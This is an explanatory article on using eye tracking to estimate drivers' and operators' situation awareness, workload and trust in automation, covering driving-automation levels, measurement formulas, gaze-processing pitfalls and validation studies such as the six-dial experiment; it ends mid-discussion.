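# Eye tracking as a real-time measure of situation awareness, workload and trust in automation

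## Situation awareness, workload and trust, and why researchers want to measure them continuously

Eye tracking records where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use these recordings to infer the mental states of pilots, plant operators and drivers who supervise automation. They are most interested in three states. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Trust in automation is the person's attitude toward the machine that does part of the job. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, but a camera can record eye movements many times a second without the person having to answer questions, and they hope to use these recordings to estimate all three continuously.

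Suppose a driver is reading a novel on a motorway while her car steers, brakes and accelerates. A few kilometres ahead, roadworks close a lane, and the car's system cannot deal with them. Before she takes back control, it matters whether she is awake and in her seat, whether she knows about the lorry coming up behind (situation awareness), whether she has mental capacity to spare (workload), and whether she will act on a warning or assume that the car will cope as it has for the past hour (trust). Regulators already require cars of this kind to check that the driver is awake and seated, but no rule yet requires them to assess the other three.

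### When a driver may look away

How much a driver's situation awareness, workload and trust matter depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that most of the field uses, defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, the driver has no obligation to monitor the road but must always be available to resume driving. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within its operating limits. The levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, whatever the person does. Someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver and is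 neglecting that role.

A non-driving-related task (NDRT) is anything a driver does besides driving while the car drives itself, such as reading or playing the search game that many experimenters give their participants. A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume control. SAE calls it a "request to intervene", and United Nations rules call it a "transition demand". Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel faster than they can return their full attention to the road. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) cites an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers busy with an NDRT were physically ready soon after the request but took over markedly worse than drivers without one.

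UN Regulation 157 sets out what a car that keeps its lane automatically must check about its driver. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control, within the last 30 seconds. If the signs lapse, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Except after a severe failure, the driver then has at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. A driver who responds by taking hold of the wheel gets control only if the system also confirms that she is attentive, which it may do from a gaze directed mainly at the road ahead, a gaze at the mirrors, or a head turned toward the driving task. The woman with the novel blinks and moves her head, so she counts as available, and one look up may be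 enough for her to count as attentive, even if she hasn't noticed the lorry.

Carmakers are divided over Level 3. BMW has dropped it from the 7 Series, where it worked at up to 60 km/h, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes has shelved its own system, which worked at up to 95 km/h, and offers an advanced Level 2 system instead, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). General Motors, however, plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports. Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, with deliveries planned for 2027. The level of automation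 matters for gaze research because the same long look at a phone is a lapse at Level 2 and normal use at Level 3.

### Defining the states

Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which Zhou and colleagues adopt, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A person can stop at any of these levels. The driver perceives the lorry when she sees it in the mirror, comprehends the situation when she realises it is gaining on her, and projects when she works out that it will be alongside just as her lane ends.

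Workload depends on the person as well as the task, since a junction that takes a learner driver's full attention takes little of a taxi driver's. It also differs from performance, because two drivers may hold their lane equally well when only one has the spare capacity to deal with an emergency.

The standard definition of trust, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The vulnerability condition is hard to meet in driving simulators, where participants know they cannot be hurt.

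Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation. Lee and See place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene before the behaviour. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload, situation awareness and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, which is why Lee and See object to definitions that treat trust itself as a behaviour. This matters for eye tracking because looking away from the road is a behaviour, so it is closer to reliance than to trust and is affected by all the other influences on reliance.

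Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of them. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also use the term resolution for how finely trust follows changes in capability. A driver who trusts her car as much in fog as in sunshine has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average. Gaze can at best indicate the person's trust, so measuring calibration also requires separate information about what the system can do.

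### How the states come apart

A driver reading a novel in an automated car may trust the car completely and know nothing about the traffic. Another driver in the same car, in heavy rain, watches every vehicle and keeps his hands close to the wheel. He is well informed, overloaded and distrustful. A third driver feels no strain because he has not noticed a lorry, so his low workload results from poor awareness.

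The states still affect one another. A 1990 paper, *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argued that building situation awareness takes active attention and inference, so it is part of a crew's workload. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), Petersen, Robert and colleagues gave drivers spoken information about the road. Zhou and colleagues report that this raised situation awareness, trust and performance on the non-driving-related task.

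Some researchers doubt that situation awareness, workload and trust are states at all. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that much of the field's vocabulary consists of folk models, labels that sound like explanations but that no observation could refute. An obvious reply is to show that the constructs respond differently to the same intervention, and Vogl, Atchley and colleagues come close to doing so in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026). They had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once, with software that could take tasks over. Across sessions, they varied whether the display explained the automation's state and reasons, and whether the aviators or the software decided when to hand a task over. The explanatory displays increased workload (η² = 0.35, where η² is the proportion of variation in the scores that a factor accounts for) and did not reliably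 change trust. Trust depended mainly on who decided the handover (η² = 0.34), and was higher when the aviators did. Situation awareness responded to both factors, and comprehension was better with the display that explained less.

That is reasonable evidence that the three states are separate. But Vogl and colleagues included eye measures among their indicators of all three, and one of their indicators of trust was how long the aviators' gaze dwelt on parts of the display. Their results therefore cannot be used to test independently whether gaze reveals trust.

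### The usual measures and what they cost

Checking a gaze measure takes a reference measure, an independent measure of the state in question. All the common ones have a price.

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze-probe test. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how many cars were behind the driver and which of them was closing in. The answers can be scored against the simulator's log, which makes SAGAT more objective than a self-rating. But real traffic can't be paused, and Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have rarely used SAGAT in naturalistic driving. The interruption can also change the driver's situation awareness. Zhou and colleagues mention a takeover study in which Köhn and colleagues decided against SAGAT because the breaks might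 draw drivers' attention back to the road, when the study was about drivers who had disengaged from it.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves, usually after the task. It combines three ratings:

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the person had available. A driver who rates her understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If the traffic thickens and demand rises to 7, her score falls to 2 even though her understanding has not changed. The formula includes something very like workload, so a gaze measure that correlates with SART may be picking up workload. Self-rating is also limited because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, people cannot report what they are not aware of. A driver who never saw a lorry may still give her understanding the highest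 rating.

Takeover performance, meaning how quickly and how well the driver resumes control, can be measured without self-report, but only after the manoeuvre that the estimate was supposed to make safer.

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version the person also compares the scales in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale wins is its weight *w*, and with ratings *r* from 0 to 100 the overall score is

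workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings. Either way, people fill in the questionnaire after the task or during a pause, and a single score covers a drive that may have included forty dull minutes and one frantic minute.

Trust questionnaires vary more. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, published in 1996, used short ratings of qualities such as the automation's competence and predictability. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury built a twelve-item scale in 2000 from words that people associate with trust and distrust. Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire has nineteen items, which separate, among other things, the system's perceived reliability, the driver's understanding of it and the driver's general readiness to trust machines. Scores from different scales are not interchangeable,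 and sometimes scores from the same scale aren't either, because researchers modify it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025), a review of Jian and colleagues' scale, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire easily undermines its validity. A short rating every few minutes can track a driver's trust through a journey, but each prompt interrupts her and makes her think about her trust in the system.

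These drawbacks explain the interest in continuous measures. A takeover can end in less time than it takes to read a questionnaire. Vogl and colleagues describe another use, adaptive automation, in which software estimates an operator's state from their physiology and behaviour, and takes on or gives back tasks when the estimate nears a limit. This requires a new estimate every few seconds, so the software cannot rely on asking the operator.

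### Which trust a study measures

In a 2015 review of the experimental literature, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the difficulty of the task, the risk, and the person's mood or confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person heard about the particular system beforehand and from how it behaves in use.

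Studies differ in which layer of trust they measure, often without mentioning it. A questionnaire that drivers complete before they have sat in the car measures disposition and reputation. After an hour's drive, answers to the same questionnaire depend heavily on learned trust, and a rating given during a rainstorm partly reflects the rain. If gaze during the drive tracks trust at all, it should track the situational and learned layers, which change from minute to minute. A weak correlation between gaze and a questionnaire from before the drive may therefore mean that gaze is a poor measure of trust, or only that the two measured different layers.

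### Reasoning backwards from the eyes

Every attempt to infer these states from gaze assumes that a state influences what a person attends to, and that attention influences where the eyes go. For example, a driver who distrusts the car attends more to the road, so she looks at it more often. Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument for situation awareness, reasoning that eye measures indicate visual attention, which is essential for perceiving, comprehending and projecting. The eye tracker records only where the eyes go, so researchers have to infer attention from gaze, and the state from attention.

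Either link can fail. A driver's eyes can rest on the road while their mind is elsewhere. An article on Audi's camera-based driver monitoring in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International said that cameras can check gaze and head posture, but that no technology could determine whether a person's mind was on driving. People also notice some movement at the edge of vision without looking at it. The link between attention and the state of interest can fail because attention also depends on other things, including the traffic and how absorbing the novel is.

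Bayes' rule shows what this does to the inference:

P(state | gaze) = P(gaze | state) × P(state) / P(gaze)

Forward experiments measure the probability of a gaze pattern given a state, P(gaze | state). Estimating a driver's state from a camera requires the reverse, P(state | gaze). Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drivers trust the car highly, and that 80 per cent of those drivers seldom look at the road, against 40 per cent of the rest. The probability that a driver who seldom looks at the road trusts the car highly is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 per cent. Now suppose everyone is playing an absorbing game, so that 90 per cent of the high-trust drivers and 80 per cent of the others seldom look at the road. The probability drops to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected without any gaze data, even though trust still affects gaze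 and the tracker works perfectly. Estimating trust from gaze therefore also requires information about the driver's task and the traffic.

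## From camera image to gaze measures

Any inference from gaze to trust starts with a number, such as twelve looks at the road in the past minute. Software produces this number by finding the eye in a video image, working out where it points, identifying what lies in that direction and grouping the results into looks. Each step introduces errors or settings that can change the number.

### From reflection to gaze direction

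Most trackers film the eye under invisible infrared light, which leaves a bright spot on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image much further than the spot does, so the line from the spot to the centre of the pupil changes with the direction of gaze. When the head shifts a little, the pupil and the spot move together and the line hardly changes.

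Software then has to convert the line into a direction, and the conversion differs from person to person. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, explain that the direction in which the pupil points is not quite the direction in which a person looks, and that no visible feature of the eye gives the difference away. The person therefore looks at between 1 and 13 targets in known positions while the software fits the conversion, a procedure called calibration. Researchers then show more targets to check the result. If **g** is the direction of gaze that the tracker reports and **t** is the direction from the eye to the target, the error is the angle between them:

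error = arccos( **g** · **t** / (|**g**| |**t**|) )

Another approach uses neural networks that learn to estimate gaze from large collections of face images, without locating the reflection. This suits mass-produced cars because it avoids the special hardware and tedious calibration that infrared trackers need. However, *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) cautions that researchers have not tested enough whether these networks are reliable in real driving. It is also hard to find out why a network gets the gaze direction wrong.

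The direction of the eye relative to the head doesn't yet locate the gaze in the car. In the horizontal plane,

gaze angle = head angle + eye-in-head angle

A driver who looks 45° to the left, toward a side mirror, may turn her head 30° and her eyes 15°, or her head 10° and her eyes 35°. Eye-tracking glasses measure only the eye's rotation relative to the head, so the researcher has to measure the head's direction separately. With a dashboard camera, the researcher can estimate both from the image of the face.

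Finally, the software extends the gaze direction from the eye until it meets something, such as a mirror, a screen or the road. The sideways miss grows with distance:

miss = distance × tan(error)

A gaze error of 0.5° is 6 millimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. An error of 4° is 3.5 metres at a distance of 50 metres, about the width of a motorway lane. *EraW-Net* (2024), a paper on estimating drivers' attention, identifies this growth in error with distance as a particular difficulty of driving. A camera with a 4° error can still tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in their lap, but not whether they are looking at a lorry or at the car beside it.

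### How accurate the trackers are

The best recordings come from laboratory trackers that film a person in front of a screen, often with the head on a chin rest. Most commercial models of this kind are accurate to about 0.5°. Zhou and colleagues placed one just in front of the monitor on which participants watched traffic videos, and recorded 2,000 samples a second.

Tracking glasses let people move, with some loss of accuracy. In tests with seated people, three models had average errors between 0.84° and 1.42°. In *How robust are wearable eye trackers* (2022), Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues asked four people to stand, walk, skip and jump while looking at a fixed target in six models, which took between 30 and 200 samples a second. Most errors were below 3° and the largest was 5.8°. These figures are the error that movement added, because the researchers first subtracted the error they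 measured while each person stood still.

Drivers wear eye-tracking glasses for long periods, and the glasses can slip. *The impact of slippage on the data quality of head-worn eye trackers* notes that glasses shift when people push them up, take them off to rub their eyes, or talk. Some newer glasses track their own position relative to the eyes and partly correct for these shifts.

To measure gaze error on the road, researchers need to know where the driver was actually looking. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2026), a driver looked at the licence plate of a nearby vehicle and said aloud which vehicle it was. Software found the plate in the video from the glasses, and the researchers compared its direction with the gaze direction the glasses recorded. After manual checks, they had 41 usable scenes. In half an hour of ordinary driving, about 80 per cent of the driver's gaze fell within 20°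 to either side of straight ahead, so accuracy in that central region matters most.

A cabin camera in a production car is further from the eye than eye-tracking glasses are, and a carmaker can't realistically ask every driver to calibrate it by looking at nine dots before setting off. Few road tests of these cameras' accuracy have been published. One tracker that needs no personal calibration was off by 4° on average when its developers tested it on 367 people, so an error of a few degrees is a reasonable assumption. Much of that error is a constant offset for each person, which can be removed using a single known target. A car could use the road ahead as that target, without asking the driver to do anything, by assuming it is where the driver looks most often while steering by hand.

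Accuracy can also drift during a recording. When the pupil widens or narrows, many trackers register a shift in gaze, sometimes of several degrees, although the eye has not turned.

The necessary sampling rate depends on what researchers want to measure. Fixations (the pauses of the eye on one spot) normally last more than 100 milliseconds, so a camera that takes 30 images a second captures each one about three times, enough to tell what a driver looked at. Saccades, the fast jumps between fixations, may last only 20 or 30 milliseconds. Researchers need 200 to 300 samples a second to measure a saccade's top speed, according to studies that Nyström and colleagues cite.

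Data loss is the share of samples in which the tracker found no gaze. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, give two formulas for it:

data loss = invalid samples / samples received

data loss = 1 − valid samples / (duration × advertised sampling rate)

The two formulas for data loss can give different results. If a tracker with an advertised rate of 100 samples a second delivers 90 valid samples in one second and skips the other ten without marking them invalid, the loss is 0 per cent by the first formula and 10 per cent by the second.

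In a car, the camera is most likely to lose track of the driver's eyes when she bends over a phone. Suppose that in one minute she looks at the road for 12 seconds and at her phone for 48, and the camera loses her eyes for 12 seconds while she is looking at the phone. She spends 20 per cent of the minute looking at the road (12/60). A researcher who drops the missing samples has only 48 seconds of data and overestimates this share as 25 per cent (12/48).

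### Sorting samples into fixations and saccades

At this point the recording is a long list of directions. The commonest way to find fixations is to compute the speed of the gaze between successive samples. Software labels the slow samples as fixation and the fast ones as saccade, and joins neighbours with the same label. An alternative looks at how tightly the samples cluster. It starts with a stretch as long as the shortest acceptable fixation and computes the spread

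D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)]

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical gaze positions. If D stays below a threshold, the stretch is a fixation, and the software lengthens it until D exceeds the threshold. *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024), a tutorial, sets out this procedure and advises adjusting both thresholds to the experiment. Typical values are a spread of 1° and a minimum duration of 60 milliseconds, which *Lazy or Efficient?* (2026) uses as its defaults. Zhou and colleagues accepted any fixation longer than 40 milliseconds, but the shortest they found lasted 93, so their limit removed nothing.

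Noise can change how many fixations the software reports, depending on the speed threshold. The gaze position recorded by eye-tracking glasses typically varies by 0.09° to 0.35° from one sample to the next even when the eye is still. At 100 samples a second, a variation of 0.3° registers as a speed of 30° per second. Suppose a driver looks at a mirror for 400 milliseconds and one noisy sample in the middle reaches 40° per second. With a threshold of 30° per second, the software reports two fixations of about 200 milliseconds, but with a threshold of 50° per second it reports one of 400. The lower threshold doubles the fixation count and halves the mean duration, but barely changes the total time on the mirror.

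Some researchers calculate the threshold from the recording itself. In *Task-dependence in scene perception* (2019), an eye movement counted as a saccade if it covered at least 0.5° and its speed exceeded eight times the typical variation in gaze speed for that trial, over at least three samples in a row. Noisier recordings therefore have higher thresholds. *Identification of fixations and saccades in eye-tracking data using adaptive threshold-based method* (2025) instead picks the threshold that produces the fewest switches between fixation and saccade. Simple speed thresholds matched its benchmark for 90 to 93 per cent of the data, and the adaptive threshold helped most when the data were noisy.

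Software may also merge fixations that lie close together, which changes every measure based on their number (*Measuring Teachers' Visual Expertise Using the Gaze Relational Index*, 2023). Readers of driving research often can't check these settings. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, found that only some behavioural studies and almost no applied ones report their minimum fixation duration, and that fewer still report speed or spread thresholds. The review also identifies a problem with smooth pursuit, the steady movement with which the eye follows a moving object. Software with only two labels may split a driver's continuous look at an overtaking car into several pieces.

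### Blinks

People blink up to about 20 times a minute, and each blink lasts 150 to 400 milliseconds. As the eyelid comes down, it covers part of the pupil, so the pupil seems to shrink and the gaze seems to jump just before the signal disappears. Analysts remove the blink from the data, usually with a small margin before and after it.

Researchers fill the gaps that blinks leave in pupil-size data, since the pupil changes slowly. Zhou and colleagues smoothed the signal, identified blinks with a 200-millisecond threshold, drew a straight line across each gap, smoothed again and converted the pupil's area to a diameter. Filling gaps in gaze direction with a straight line would add false looks at places between the two ends. A safer rule is to leave the gap empty but count the look as unbroken if the gaze is on the same object before and after, and the gap is no longer than a blink.

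### Assigning gaze to areas of interest

An area of interest (AOI) is a region of the scene that researchers define so they can count the gaze directed at it. In a car, the usual AOIs are the road ahead, the three mirrors, the instrument panel, the centre screen and whatever the driver is reading or playing. Software assigns each fixation either to the AOI whose outline contains it or to the AOI whose centre is nearest, and labels the rest "none".

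An area of interest has to be large enough to allow for the tracker's error. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a margin at least as large as the error. A rear-view mirror 6 centimetres tall and 60 centimetres away covers less than 6° vertically, so with an error of 4°, a look at the middle of the mirror can be recorded as a look at the windscreen. An experimenter can enlarge the area, but then some looks at the road just below the mirror will count as looks at the mirror. Hooge and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas to see whether the conclusion holds.

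Glasses add a complication because every head turn moves the mirrors and screens around in the recorded video. People can label the video by hand, but one group needed nine minutes for each minute of recording. Annotators are also biased towards people, and more often assign a gaze point to a person than to an object when it lies equally far from both. Petersen and colleagues avoided hand-labelling by attaching printed markers to every monitor of their simulator and to the touchscreen on which drivers did their other task. Software can use the markers to find each surface in the video and convert the gaze into a position on it.

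Successive fixations on the same area make up a glance. If a driver's fixations land on road, road, road, phone, phone, road, she has made six fixations and three glances, two of them at the road. Glances are less sensitive than fixations to the speed threshold, because a look at the mirror that is split into two fixations is still one glance.

### The measures

In the formulas below, T is the length of the recording. The driver makes N fixations with durations d₁ to d_N, and n glances at the road with durations g₁ to g_n.

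| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixation count | N |
| Mean fixation duration | (d₁ + … + d_N) / N |
| Dwell proportion of an area | time on the area / T |
| Monitoring frequency | n / T, in glances per minute |
| Monitoring ratio | (g₁ + … + g_n) / T |
| Mean glance duration | (g₁ + … + g_n) / n |
| Time to first fixation | time of first fixation on the area − time of the event |
| Pupil change | mean diameter in the period − mean diameter in the baseline |

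The monitoring ratio is the dwell proportion of the road. Time to first fixation is measured from an event such as a takeover request. A driver who never looks up has no time to first fixation, and leaving such drivers out makes the group seem quicker than it was. The pupil baseline has to come from a period with similar light, because light also changes pupil size. A rise from a baseline of 4.0 millimetres to 4.2 millimetres is a change of 0.2 millimetres, or 5 per cent.

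In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) add a measure from aviation that they call neglect latency, the time between one look at an area and the next. They link it to accidents in which pilots kept watching a few displays and missed a change on another, such as a falling airspeed.

Gaze dispersion measures how widely a person looks around. With m gaze samples at positions (xᵢ, yᵢ), and mean position (x̄, ȳ),

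dispersion = √( (1/m) Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − x̄)² + (yᵢ − ȳ)² ] )

Niehorster and colleagues use this formula to measure a tracker's noise while the eye is still. Over a minute of driving, the driver's own scanning accounts for most of the result. They also give the area of an ellipse that holds a chosen share P of the samples:

area = 2kπ σx σy √(1 − ρ²), with k = −ln(1 − P)

Here σx and σy are the horizontal and vertical standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two directions. Neither formula depends on what the person is looking at, so a driver who alternates between the road and a tablet can have the same dispersion as one who checks every mirror.

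Two entropy measures describe how the gaze is spread over areas, and how predictably it moves between them. If pᵢ is the share of fixations on area i, the stationary entropy is

Hₛ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If pᵢⱼ is the probability that a fixation on area i precedes one on area j, the transition entropy is

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Stationary entropy and transition entropy are both measured in bits. Take a driver who divides her fixations equally between road, mirror and phone, and never fixates the same area twice in a row. Her stationary entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If she always goes from road to mirror to phone and back to the road, her next move is certain and her transition entropy is 0. If she picks at random between the other two areas each time, it is 1 bit. Estimating transition entropy takes a lot of data, because six areas allow 30 different moves between areas and a driver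 who makes 20 glances in a minute can't make them all. Estimates from short recordings therefore tend to be too low.

### Monitoring frequency and monitoring ratio

Suppose that in 60 seconds driver A glances at the road 12 times for one second each, driver B 4 times for three seconds each, and driver C 6 times for four seconds each.

| Driver | Glances per minute | Mean glance | Monitoring ratio | Average gap between glances |
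|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 s | 20% | 4 s |
| B | 4 | 3 s | 20% | 12 s |
| C | 6 | 4 s | 40% | 6 s |

Researchers often call both frequency and ratio "monitoring". If they hold that drivers who trust the car monitor it less, a team that measures frequency will conclude that A trusts the car less than B does. A team that measures the ratio will find no difference between the same two drivers. With A and C the teams would contradict each other outright, because A looks twice as often but C looks for twice as long in total. No error by the tracker is involved. The measures are linked by

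monitoring ratio = monitoring frequency × mean glance duration

so a change in glance duration can pull them apart. The gaps matter for safety as well. At 100 km/h, B's car travels about 330 metres between one look and the next, and A's about 110.

The choice between counting fixations and measuring their duration sometimes makes little practical difference. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of fixations on each mirror correlated so strongly with the time spent looking at it that they dropped the durations from their model. But their participants watched clips of at most 20 seconds and had no other task to draw their eyes away, so the result may not apply to a driver who is reading.

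Blinks can also change glance frequency more than monitoring ratio. At 20 blinks a minute, each of B's three-second glances contains one blink on average. If the software ends a glance whenever the eye closes, B's glance frequency doubles to 8 per minute. With blinks of 0.3 seconds, his monitoring ratio falls only from 20 to 18 per cent.

### How long a window to use

A researcher analysing a finished drive can average a gaze measure over the whole drive, but a car estimating the driver's state in real time has to calculate it over a recent window, such as the last 10 or 60 seconds, and recalculate it as the window moves.

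Short windows give noisy estimates. If driver A's glances come at random moments, at an average of 12 per minute, a 10-second window holds two on average. The count typically varies by about the square root of that average, 1.4, so the estimate is 12 glances per minute give or take 8.5. With a 60-second window the margin is about 3.5, and with five minutes about 1.5. Even if driver B looks up for exactly three seconds in every fifteen, a 10-second window can show a monitoring ratio anywhere between 0 and 30 per cent, depending on when it starts.

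Measures taken over long windows respond slowly to changes in gaze. If driver A stops looking at the road, a 60-second window still contains eight glances 20 seconds later, while a 10-second window contains none. The right length depends on the use. A window of a few minutes may be enough to measure trust that builds up over a journey, but a car that has just asked its driver to take over may have only 10 seconds to detect whether she has looked at the road. The time since her last glance needs no window and is always up to date, but it can't distinguish a driver who seldom looks from one who looks often but is between glances.

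Live processing also rules out some of the cleaning that researchers can do after recording. To draw a line across a blink, the software has to wait for the first sample after the eye reopens, and a filter that averages the samples on both sides of each point has to wait for the later ones. *Vision toolkit part 1* also lists delays from camera exposure, image transfer and computation. Few researchers have had to deal with these limits so far. *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States* (2025), a review of 90 studies that applied machine learning to eye data, found that all of them estimated people's states after the fact.

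## What gaze shows about situation awareness

Researchers who infer situation awareness from gaze use two kinds of measure. Totals add up how much a person looks at relevant areas, for example the number of fixations on the mirrors or the share of time spent looking at the road. Event-linked measures record whether a person looks at a change in the scene within a set time. If a driver checks her mirrors ten times in a minute but misses a lorry that pulls out just after the last look, only an event-linked measure would register the mistake. Event-linked measures are much rarer, probably because they require a moment-by-moment record of what was happening in each area, in addition to the eye tracker and list of areas that both kinds need.

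### Agreement with direct tests

Most of the evidence compares gaze totals with direct tests of situation awareness, such as the freeze-probe test SAGAT and the self-rating SART. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 articles that reported both a direct test and a physiological measure, most often eye tracking. Scores on the direct tests correlated with eye movements that people control, such as how often and how long they fixate, but not with blink rate or pupil size.

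The counts behind that finding appear in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews. At least one eye measure correlated significantly with the score in four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant, three of the five that used SART, and one of the two that used CARS, another self-rating scale.

The figure of four out of ten may overstate or understate the link between eye measures and awareness. If a team tests ten unrelated eye measures at the usual 5 per cent threshold, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant correlation by luck. Small studies can also miss real correlations, since with 20 participants a true correlation of 0.3 reaches significance only about one time in four. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* counts 16 papers in Zhang and colleagues' review with both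 eye measures and awareness scores, and reports that few of them were designed to test the link.

A missing correlation between gaze and SAGAT could also be due to a flaw in SAGAT. Moens and colleagues report that where gaze did not correlate with the direct test, it was still associated with task performance, and more strongly than the direct test was. Either gaze was measuring awareness that the test had missed, or it was measuring something else that helps performance, such as effort.

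Moens and colleagues treat eye tracking as an indirect measure of situation awareness. It also responds to workload, emotion and the task, and it captures only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. The reviews they examined gave no figures for its reliability, meaning how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. Moens and colleagues suggest SAGAT as current best practice where the task can be paused. One of the 14 reviews covered only driving and found that drivers whose gaze was more spread out had better situation awareness, but it did not state which test of awareness the gaze measures were compared with.

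### The six-dial experiment

The best-known event-linked measure comes from a task much simpler than driving. In the 1980s John Senders asked five people to watch six dials, and found that they looked more often at dials whose pointers moved faster. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) point out in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* that Senders did not record the pointers' positions in step with the eye movements, so he could tell how often people looked at each dial but not whether they looked when a pointer was doing something important.

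De Winter, Eisma and Cabrall, in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, analysed an experiment that recorded both. For about ten minutes, 86 people watched six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and they wrote down the state of the dials on paper, as in a freeze-probe test. The gaze measure was

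sampling score = crossings at which the person looked at the dial / all crossings

A look counted if it came within half a second of the crossing. Performance was the share of crossings that the person detected.

The sampling score correlated with performance at r = 0.78 across people and r = 0.31 across individual crossings. Freeze-probe scores were low and only weakly associated with performance. De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements, measured against the state of the scene, are a better basis for measuring situation awareness than SAGAT, which depends on what people can remember and put into words.

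The correlation between looking and detecting is 0.31 at single crossings and 0.78 when averaged over many. At a single crossing, each person either looks or doesn't and either presses or doesn't, so luck plays a large part, and averaging removes most of it. The higher figure also includes lasting differences between people, since a bored participant looks less and presses less throughout. A car that has to decide now whether its driver has noticed the lorry must judge a single event, so the lower figure is the relevant one. If people looked at half the crossings and detected half of them, a correlation of 0.31 would mean that they detected about 66 per cent of the crossings they looked at and 34 per cent of the others.

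The score has a weakness too, because some of it comes from scanning quickly. If the half-second limit applies on both sides of the crossing, a person who moves to the next dial every half-second, and so returns to each dial every three seconds, will be looking at the right dial for about half the crossings without responding to the pointers.

It is also debatable whether the experiment tested situation awareness. Performance meant spotting a crossing, which is hard to do without looking at the dial, so the task almost guarantees a strong link between looking and performing. Performance is also distinct from awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. De Winter and colleagues could reply that awareness in such a task consists of sampling the right dial at the right time. But Endsley's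 definition also includes understanding what one has seen, and there is very little to understand about a pointer crossing a line.

### More looking with lower scores

Several studies have found that people who fixate more do better on freeze probes, as we would expect if looking more meant knowing more. Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers*, cite one with a rank correlation of 0.61 between fixation time and SAGAT score, but they found the opposite in their own experiment.

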